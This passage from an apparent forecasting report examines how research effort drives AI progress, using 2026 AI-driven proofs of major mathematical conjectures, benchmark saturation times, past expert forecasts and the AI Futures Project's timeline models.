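A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it found that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to the news site Decrypt, Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which Google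 attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

A steadily rising index is good evidence against a large speed-up in Google's overall progress, but much weaker evidence of how much of the research AI was doing. Suppose progress gets harder, so that maintaining the pace requires 60% more research labour each year. If Google's workforce grew by only 20% a year, AI would have to make each person a third more productive every year to fill the gap. The index would then rise as steadily as if Google had hired all the extra people and used no AI. Steady waiting times for mathematical conjectures are ambiguous for the same reason.

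In Google's explanation for Argon, computing power can be measured, but organisational investment could mean better management, more staff or a decision to concentrate on one model. None of the measures of research input discussed so far would capture all three. A single model above the trend is also too little evidence to show how much each cause contributed.

By late November, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, Google DeepMind was attributing Gemini's advances to AI systems that help build their successors. AI agents already controlled part of the computing resources for developing future versions. This needn't contradict the October report. AI can do a great deal of research without changing the overall pace, and its contribution may have grown in the meantime. But outsiders can't tell whether Google and Anthropic differ in how much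 AI helps them without figures for staff, computing power and AI use over the same months.

Some of those figures may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate computing power, and includes a first snapshot from Anthropic. Repeated releases from several companies would begin to supply the figures missing from the spending formula, namely how much computing power goes to experiments and how much to AI researchers. These releases would be most informative if the inputs stopped growing together, for example if a company's computing power levelled off while its use of AI kept rising.

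## What happened when AI joined mathematical research

When research input grows steadily, several views of how effort affects progress fit the same record of dates. A sudden jump in input should help to separate them, because some imply that the hazard stays the same and others that it rises in proportion to input. Mathematics in 2025 and 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment with such a jump. Until then, people had done nearly all the work of resolving conjectures, and within about a year AI systems were settling famous ones.

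### Forecasts that assumed no jump

Hisano and Sornette's list has 84 open conjectures, so at their hazard of 1% a year, mathematicians should resolve about 0.8 of them each year. Sempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* set up a more explicit test in January 2023. Sempere took 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, along with the year each was posed (sometimes approximate), and applied Laplace's rule with each year as a trial. The table compares his forecasts with the number of resolutions that a constant hazard implies for the same list.

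| Period from January 2023 | Laplace's rule (90% interval) | Constant hazard of 1% | Constant hazard of 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 | 12 |

The three-year period ended in January 2026, before most of the important AI results. Sempere had posted no outcome on the experiment's page by August 2026, and there seems to be no published count, even a partial one, of how many of the 206 conjectures have been resolved. Anyone could still use the solution dates to count those resolved within the three years. That count would be a fairly clean test of Laplace's rule, though Sempere's intervals are probably too narrow because he treats the conjectures as independent, when one new method can resolve several at once.

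### The conjectures AI has settled

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The table lists the conjecture with other well-known problems that AI settled over the next six months, sometimes with human help.

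| Problem | What it concerns | Posed | Outcome in 2026 | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | How often the same distance can occur among points in a plane | 1946 | Disproved in May | 80 |
| Cycle double cover conjecture | Covering a network with loops that use each link twice | About 1976 | Proved in July | About 50 |
| Jacobian conjecture | When a map made of polynomials can be reversed | 1939 | Disproved in July | 87 |
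| Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture | The cost of sending each shipment through a network by a single route | About 1996 | Disproved in July | About 30 |
| Maxwell's conjecture | How many points of zero force a set of electric charges can create | 1873 | Disproved in July | 153 |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions | 2000, as a Millennium Prize Problem | Solved in September | 26 |
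| Local smoothing conjecture | How sharply waves can focus | 1991 | Proved in October | 35 |
| Riemann hypothesis | How regularly the prime numbers are spaced | 1859 | Proved in November | 167 |

Romero gives the age of the Riemann hypothesis in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), and an earlier essay by Romero gives the ages of the four problems settled in July. OpenAI described the local smoothing proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

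The problems in the table are the ones that made the news, so they aren't a representative sample of what AI can solve, and we can't infer much about conjectures in general from their average wait of nearly 80 years. The dates also leave out partial progress. For the Riemann hypothesis, they show none before the proof in November, but OpenAI had published a proof of a weaker version six weeks earlier, in October. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all have a real part of exactly 1/2, and OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

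Humans also did some of the work. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. By his account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours, but *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a dispute over how much the solution relied on earlier human research.

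P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem were still unsolved in late November, according to the Yam News report on the Millennium Prize Problems.

### Counting the failures

A list of successes can't show how often AI succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". On 1 August, for example, OpenAI announced ten new results, each on a problem with no progress on its main question for at least a decade. But Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried. One of its researchers did say that the model had failed on other major problems, apparently including some Millennium Prize Problems.

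A few sources give both the attempts and the successes.

| Date in 2026 | AI system | Problems attempted | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agent that writes computer-checked proofs | 353 statements of open Erdős problems | 9 (3%) | A few hundred dollars |
| May | The same agent | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | 44 (9%) | Not given |
| August–September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 68 difficult Erdős problems | 2 (3%) | At most $300 |
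| August–September | Four other models | The same 68 | 0 | At most $300 |
| October | OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 | About 234 (6%) | Roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |

The first two rows come from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Even a computer-checked proof may not resolve the original problem, because the statement it proves may be only part of that problem. The agent's nine successes covered seven Erdős problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* counts only four of those as unambiguously resolved.

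The last row describes OpenAI's release of 6 October, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed within days. OpenAI reported results on 372 problems and said it had fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete computer-checked proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to change the success rate much.

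These percentages don't form a trend, because each row covers different problems. They are also chances of success per attempt, whereas a hazard is a chance per year. Comparing AI with the earlier record requires a list of open problems and a count of how many are solved in a given period, whoever solves them.

The Erdős problems come closest to this. At the end of October 2025, Thomas Bloom's index listed 1,105 of them, and mathematicians had solved 420. If the problems were about 50 years old on average, that implies a hazard of about 1% a year, the same as Hisano and Sornette's estimate for a different list. By August 2026, the number of open problems had fallen from 685 to 652, a rate of about 6% a year.

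That rate only roughly measures the number of new proofs. If Bloom added problems to the index in the meantime, more than 33 were solved. But some problems leave the open list because somebody finds an old solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* give better evidence. Thomas Bloom chose them in August 2026 from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open, looking for the most difficult and interesting. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. By 29 October, *FrontierMath Erdős* listed 17 as solved, counting solutions by people as well as by AI. At the old hazard rate of 1% a year, we would expect 0.17 solutions in three months, so these problems were solved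 about 100 times as fast.

Selective reporting can't explain this, because Thomas Bloom chose the 68 problems in advance and the count includes all of them. But the 17 solutions aren't independent, since many came at once in OpenAI's October release, and nobody knows whether the next three months will bring another burst. Erdős problems may also suit AI better than most mathematics does, and a new public benchmark draws attention to its problems.

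### What a tenfold jump in effort should do

Suppose effort on a list of conjectures has long grown by 2% a year and the hazard is 1%. If yearly effort then suddenly rises tenfold and stays there, the views of how effort matters give very different forecasts.

| Assumption | Hazard just after the jump | Hazard ten years later | Solved within one year | Solved within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
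| Only calendar time counts | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Severe crowding | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2% | 22% |
| Logarithmic returns | 10% | 3.3% | 9% | 42% |
| A fixed chance per researcher-year | 10% | 10% | 10% | 63% |

The first row also applies to Hisano and Sornette's model. They argue more broadly that growth in the number of researchers hides the true distribution of waiting times, but this implies nothing about a jump.

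The second row uses the exponent of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess software. With that exponent, ten times the effort produces about 2.5 times the immediate progress.

The third row uses the Pareto version of logarithmic returns. Past effort equals 50 years of work at the old pace, and each year after the jump adds ten years' worth, so cumulative effort doubles in five years and the hazard halves to 5%. Davidson prefers to count effort in percentage increases, which gives the same pattern of a sharp rise followed by a slow decline.

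A constant hazard of 1% clearly doesn't fit the results, since it predicts 0.17 solutions and there were 17. Even a hazard ten times higher would predict fewer than two. To explain a hundredfold rise, effort must have increased about 100-fold if each researcher-year has a fixed chance of success, about 150-fold if returns are logarithmic, and more than 100,000-fold if crowding is as severe as in the second row. It is therefore hard to believe that the chance of solving these problems responds only modestly to effort, unless AI contributed something other than more of the same effort.

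The results can't yet show whether returns to effort are logarithmic or each researcher-year has a fixed chance of success, because the two assumptions give almost identical forecasts for the first year. The forecasts differ greatly after ten years, but only if effort stays level. AI models will keep improving in the meantime, so a hazard that stays high could mean either that returns haven't diminished or that better models have offset the decline.

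Sempere's five-year count, due in January 2028, will have a similar problem. Suppose the hazard for the conjectures on his list was 1% a year until May 2026. If it stays at 1%, about 10 of the 206 conjectures should be solved by the deadline. If it rose 2.5-fold in May 2026, about 15 should be solved, and if it rose tenfold, about 35. Laplace's rule gives 11 to 24. A count of 15 would therefore fit Laplace's rule and a lower hazard followed by a modest jump equally well.

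### How much effort AI added

Nobody knows how large the jump in input was, and estimates depend heavily on the unit used. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result in its October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, trying 4,000 problems at $100 to $1,000 each cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That would pay for roughly three to 27 mathematicians for one year at $150,000 each.

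If the annual hazard for those 4,000 problems was 1%, the whole profession would have solved about 40 a year and needed almost six years to solve 234. Measured by the work mathematicians would have needed to get the same results, research input grew enormously, but it hardly grew in dollars if we leave out the cost of training the model. The first measure can't be used to test how solutions depend on effort, because it is calculated from the number of solutions.

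Results on the 68 Erdős problems suggest that better AI mattered more than greater spending. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two with a budget of up to $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. Within about two months, a stronger OpenAI model had solved many more, probably at a similar average cost per result. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI's test allows one attempt and requires a computer-checked proof within the budget, while OpenAI may have tried a problem several times and formalised the proof afterwards. In Epoch AI's test, some models may find a correct argument but reach the spending limit while formalising it.

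Adding AI also differs from adding mathematicians in ways that a count of researcher-years leaves out. For the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI's model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. A mathematician usually knows only a few fields well, so ten times as many mathematicians might not have made that connection.

AI effort is also spread across problems differently from human effort. Few people would work through a list of 4,000 problems from every area of mathematics, but a company can run a model on all of them. If an Erdős problem had received only a few days of serious work, one AI attempt could multiply the total effort on it several times over, while an attempt of the same size would add almost nothing to the total for the Riemann hypothesis. The increase in effort therefore varied by problem, and part of the burst of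 solutions probably came from problems that people had neglected.

### Whether the easy problems went first

Many of AI's earliest successes were on easy problems. Thomas Bloom says many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. He also says their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture.

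Disproofs may also have been easier for AI than proofs at first. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a general conjecture, and of the five problems in the table above that AI settled by the end of July, four were conjectures that turned out to be false. But counterexamples made up only 21% of the results in the October release. Finding a counterexample isn't necessarily simple, either. Tao thought it highly unlikely that Claude had found its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by brute force.

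The amount of computing used also suggests that the problems varied widely in difficulty. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, thousands of times as much as for a typical October result. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, so Leech and colleagues infer that it also took far more than three hours. Cotton-Barratt assumed a similarly wide range of difficulty when he derived logarithmic returns.

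But AI solved some of the most important problems before many that mathematicians consider minor. Leech and colleagues report that the October results included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. OpenAI's model therefore got results on at least 18% of the problems it tried from that list, compared with about 8% of the rest. Importance isn't the same as difficulty, and OpenAI may have put more computing into the famous problems. Still, the model settled the Riemann hypothesis while hundreds of lesser-known Erdős problems were probably still open.

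Problems that are easy for AI only partly overlap with those that are easy for people. This weakens any forecast that uses a problem's age or fame to judge how soon AI will solve it. A conjecture that has been open for a century is probably hard for mathematicians, but settling it may only require combining ideas that no one person knew all of.

An experiment could settle some of this without waiting ten years. Epoch AI's benchmark has a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, so someone could run one unchanged model on the unsolved problems with $300 each, then $3,000, then $30,000. If the model solved a similar share of the remaining problems after each tenfold increase, returns to AI effort on that list would be roughly logarithmic. If the chance of success on most problems instead rose in proportion to spending until they were solved, a fixed chance per unit of effort would describe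 the results better.

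## How much the choice of view changes a milestone forecast

Until someone runs such an experiment, forecasters must choose an assumption about effort without knowing which one is right. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. Suppose a milestone now has a hazard of 2% a year, and research input in its field has long grown by 10% a year. The table shows the chance that researchers reach the milestone within ten years.

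| Assumption | Input stops growing | Input keeps growing at 10% | Growth doubles to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only calendar time counts | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Logarithmic returns (α = 0.2) | 13% | 18% | 25% |
| A fixed chance per researcher-year | 18% | 29% | 47% |

In the first row the chance is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 10), or 18%, and research input doesn't enter the calculation.

The other rows use a simple unit of effort, one year of work at the present pace. A field that has long grown by 10% a year has done ten units so far. Over the next ten years it will do another 10 if input stops growing, 17.2 if growth continues at 10%, and 31.9 if the growth rate doubles to 20%. If each researcher-year has the same chance of reaching the milestone, the hazard is 2% per unit, so continued growth gives a 29% chance of reaching it within ten years (1 − e^(−0.02 × 17.2)).

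Under logarithmic returns, the chance depends on how many times larger total effort becomes. The exponent α is the hazard divided by the growth rate, here 0.2. If input stops growing, total effort doubles from 10 units to 20, and the chance is 1 − (10/20)^0.2, or 13%. If input keeps growing at the same rate, total effort reaches 27.2 units and the chance is 18%. If the growth rate doubles, total effort reaches 41.9 units and the chance is 25%.

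Calendar time and logarithmic returns give the same forecast as long as the field keeps growing as before, so someone who expects that growth to continue doesn't need to choose between them. A fixed chance per researcher-year gives a higher forecast even if growth continues unchanged, but it implies that the hazard has been rising by 10% a year. A long record of similar milestones should show whether that is plausible.

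The spread also depends on the length of the forecast. Over three years, all nine numbers in the table would lie between 5% and 8%. Over twenty years, they would range from 20% to more than 99%.

In AI the assumptions diverge much sooner, because input grows quickly. The world's stock of AI chips, for example, grows 3.3-fold a year. If input keeps growing at that rate, a milestone with a 20% hazard has a 45% chance of being reached within three years under both calendar time and logarithmic returns, but is almost certain to be reached under a fixed chance per unit of input. If growth stops, the chance under logarithmic returns is 23%.

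Working out all three forecasts takes a few minutes. If they would lead to the same decision, the forecaster can stop there. Otherwise, the next step is to look for a set of similar milestones.

### Estimating the effect of effort from many milestones

The forecaster should fix the list before looking at outcomes, for example by taking every benchmark that AI developers reported in a given year. The list must include milestones that nobody has reached. For each year, the forecaster also records the field's yearly input, L, and its cumulative effort, E, and then fits the equation

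h = m × L^p / E^q

Here m sets the overall pace, p describes how the hazard responds to this year's work, and q describes how much the hazard falls as past work accumulates. If p and q are both 0, only calendar time counts. If both are 1, returns are logarithmic and m equals α. If p is 1 and q is 0, each researcher-year has a fixed chance of success.

The data have one entry per milestone for each year it was open, which is 1 if researchers reached it that year and 0 if they didn't. A benchmark released at the start of 2022 and passed during 2025 has three 0s and a 1. If it is still open at the end of 2025, it has four 0s and counts as censored. The equation gives each 1 a probability of 1 − e^(−h) and each 0 a probability of e^(−h). The best estimates of m, p and q are the values that make the full set of entries most likely.

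This method fails when growth is steady. If L and E both grow at rate g, the hazard grows at (p − q)g, so the data can determine only the difference between the exponents. Suppose the hazard has stayed at 2% while input grew by 10%. Then all of the following fit the data perfectly.

| p | q | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

A flat hazard is evidence against a fixed chance per researcher-year if the milestones are about equally hard. If they aren't, the easy ones are reached first, and the estimate of q will be above zero even when no single milestone has become harder. To choose between calendar time and logarithmic returns, the forecaster needs data in which research input didn't grow steadily, or at least didn't grow at the same rate everywhere.

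Comparing subfields with different growth rates can help distinguish the two views. Under logarithmic returns, the hazard is α times the growth rate, so milestones in a subfield growing at 20% should be reached four times as often as those in one growing at 5%. If only calendar time counts, they should be reached equally often. But this comparison works only if the two subfields' milestones are equally hard, and difficulty is what the forecaster was trying to measure.

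A sudden change in funding, like the jump in effort on mathematics, is more informative. The immediate rise in the hazard mainly reflects p, because cumulative effort has had little time to change. The rate at which the hazard then declines reflects q.

Slowdowns take longer to provide useful evidence. Take 100 milestones like the one in the forecast table. Ten years after growth stops, researchers should have reached about 18 of them if only calendar time counts and 13 under logarithmic returns, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. Telling the two views apart with reasonable confidence would take about 400 milestones. A slowdown in AI might also affect computing power and staff together, since the same money pays for both. Whitfill and colleagues show that in that case their forecast holds whether or not researchers matter to algorithmic progress, so we couldn't tell from such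 a slowdown which input had been responsible.

### How long AI benchmarks last

No study seems to have fitted this equation to AI milestones. Many milestone dates are available, though, and many recent waits are short. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, which was written to be hard for AI and to favour human experts, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year.

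Times to human level are harder to find than times to saturation, but some exist. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart from the International AI Safety Report in which models went from near-random answers on PhD-level science questions (33%) to expert level (70%) within 15 months. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, human experts score 1. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, although the later figure covers only five of the seven problems.

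Robotics provides a small group of benchmarks, some passed and some still open. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once the best system should succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. Four benchmarks that were hard at release were saturated after 7, 16, 21 and at most 12 months. A fifth, RoboDojo, was still open after four months, though the share of its tasks with that success rate had already risen from 11% to 44%. That makes four saturations in a combined 60 months, or one every 15 months. Leaving out RoboDojo would lower the average only to 14 months, because it had been open so briefly. A sixth benchmark provides no useful waiting time, because an existing model could already do it at release.

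Short waits on recent benchmarks don't by themselves show that progress has sped up. Suppose models always take five years on average to pass a benchmark, with a constant hazard. They will have passed 95% of the benchmarks released 15 years ago, after an average of 4.2 years, and 33% of those released two years ago, after an average of 11 months. Anyone who lists only the passed benchmarks will see waits shrink by more than three quarters, although the hazard is the same. A fair comparison would use the share of each generation passed within two years of release, which is 33% for both.

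Selection affects the record in other ways. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* also reproduces a count by Ott and colleagues (2022), who found that only 51% of 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. A study of trends has to leave out the rest, which probably include both benchmarks that were solved immediately and ones that nobody cared about. Akhtar and colleagues took many of their benchmarks from developers' reports, but only if at least five reports had used them, which excludes tests that developers quickly abandoned.

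The definition of a milestone matters too. The same study judges saturation only by the gaps between the top models' scores, so a benchmark can count as saturated when those scores are far below human level. Models can also pass human level on a benchmark that still separates them well. A forecaster who assumed that AI had reached human level on the study's saturated benchmarks would get many of the dates wrong.

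Easier targets probably don't explain short waits. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI argues that designers can no longer challenge AI's reasoning with text-only, easily graded problems that human experts can solve within hours. Designers now have to give up at least one of these features, for instance by setting much longer tasks or problems that no human has solved. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, so designers have ways to make a test last.

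Harder tests also take longer to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that timing two experts on each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars. Models might saturate such a benchmark before its designers finished it. The milestones that would best show whether progress is still speeding up may therefore never have a start date or a human score.

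### Comparing predictions with what happened

Dated predictions avoid some of these problems because the list of milestones is fixed in advance, and forecasters who know how hard a test is can allow for it.

A 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* checked the answers in 2023. By its count, the researchers had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and it had publicly reached ten. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.19, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. If they had predicted every milestone 1.5 times later, the score would have been 0.26, and 1.5 times sooner, 0.27. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* similarly concluded that the experts in this survey had judged the pace "just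 right".

Later forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated scores on several language and mathematics benchmarks. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, underestimated AI progress most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A commenter on a forum copy of AI Impacts' analysis complained that a 2022 expert survey still placed several milestones about five years away, although ChatGPT reached them within months. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* repeated the survey in 2023 and found that the median predicted date for human-level AI had moved 13 years earlier.

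Forecasts for 2025 did better. Around the start of that year, 421 people predicted the best scores that AI would achieve by its end.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
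| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |

But these forecasters were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Forecasts by broader panels have failed sooner. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems, though later sets may be harder.

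AI nearly reached another panel's forecast before the survey had closed. In the survey behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

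### Why AI milestones seem to arrive sooner

These results suggest that, at some point after 2022, AI milestones began to arrive sooner than most experts expected. The comparison is imperfect because each survey asked different people about different things. A forecast can also fail because people misjudged a test's difficulty, even if progress hasn't sped up. Still, nearly all the large errors in the later surveys are in the same direction, and separate measures of AI capability show an acceleration in 2024.

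Not all the evidence agrees. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* estimates that, on technical and scientific benchmarks, AI passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. It forecasts that AI will match top performers in October 2027. The intervals between these steps aren't getting shorter, but nobody knows whether the steps are equally large, and data on human scores are sparse.

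Selection can explain part of the fall in benchmark lifetimes, but not why forecasters underestimated scores on tests they had chosen in advance. Easier targets are also a poor explanation, because designers have been making tests harder, which should hide a speed-up.

The choice of view matters for the remaining explanation, research input. Under logarithmic returns, the long, steady growth in training compute should have kept the hazard constant, so a rising hazard would need another cause, such as work by AI systems or a new training method. With a fixed chance per unit of input, the hazard should have risen even without such a change. Separating these explanations would require knowing how much effort went into each benchmark, which developers don't publish.

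Chance also affects when individual milestones are reached. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* modelled how records improve, first in video games, where players compete for the fastest time, and then on machine learning benchmarks. If the same pattern holds for both, about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times as large as recent ones. A benchmark with a dozen successive records would then have about a one in five chance of at least one such jump, which could bring a milestone forward by years without any change in effort.

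### How the AI Futures Model handles effort and difficulty

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones without using the dates of earlier ones. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Like the economists' approach to difficulty, the project's method estimates how quickly a technology is improving, then how much better it must become.

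In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the technology is effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Software efficiency follows Jones's equation, so each further gain takes more research. Research effort depends on three things:

- the computing power available for experiments
- the coding done by people and AI systems
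- research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them

Coding and experiments complement each other, so a company with plenty of programmers still has to wait for its experiments. Both also have diminishing returns. With the default settings, four times as much coding labour counts as only twice as much, and ten times the computing power for experiments counts as about 4.5 times as much. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster.

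Difficulty therefore enters the model twice. Jones's equation determines how much harder software becomes to improve, and a threshold specifies how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The threshold is more troublesome because in December 2025 the group set it by extrapolating METR's time horizon and then guessing which task length would be enough.

Their earlier forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), shows how much depends on the shape of that extrapolation. It started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, needed a time horizon of ten years, which is about 16 doublings if those are working years. At a constant pace, the doublings take six years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, which Lifland thought about equally likely, they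 take three years, and the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

With Lifland's parameters, the December model moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The group gives an approximate breakdown of the delay.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before it reaches the milestone | 2 years |
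| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from correcting an error about returns to research. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would also grow twice as fast forever. Under Jones's equation, the extra growth fades because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner.

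Expected growth in inputs accounts for only one year of the five. The assumption about how the time horizon grows can matter more. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, calculated that with his own parameters, assuming a constant doubling time instead of ever faster doublings would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the constant doubling time were about four months, in line with the most recent data, the forecast would be 2030.

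Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts the other way, bringing Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. Neither change was a response to new data on research input.

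In its next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because it trusted this threshold more. Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present uplift were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, reaching 20 would take 13 months.

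This simple version is a calendar forecast, because nothing in it would change if companies stopped buying chips. The full model uses the present uplift and its growth to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, so a slowdown in computing power or hiring would delay the milestone. Revenue and the time horizon give two other estimates of that threshold. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him much the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, since all three rely on the same model of how fast effective compute grows.

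The update also corrected an attribution error. For simplicity, the old version treated current progress as if people did all the research. Once AI contributes noticeably, effective compute grows faster than this implies, so the old version underestimated how much effective compute each gain in ability required. It then applied that estimate to a future in which AI does much more of the research, which made its forecasts too early.

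But its figures for computing power and staff dated from the previous December, and one of the forecasters had since come to expect more spending on AI. The published dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. A reader who wants a forecast that allows for a pause or a chip shortage has to change the inputs. The updated model can simulate policies that restrict computing power, but only some of its parameters are based on data, and the group calls the others intuitive guesses.
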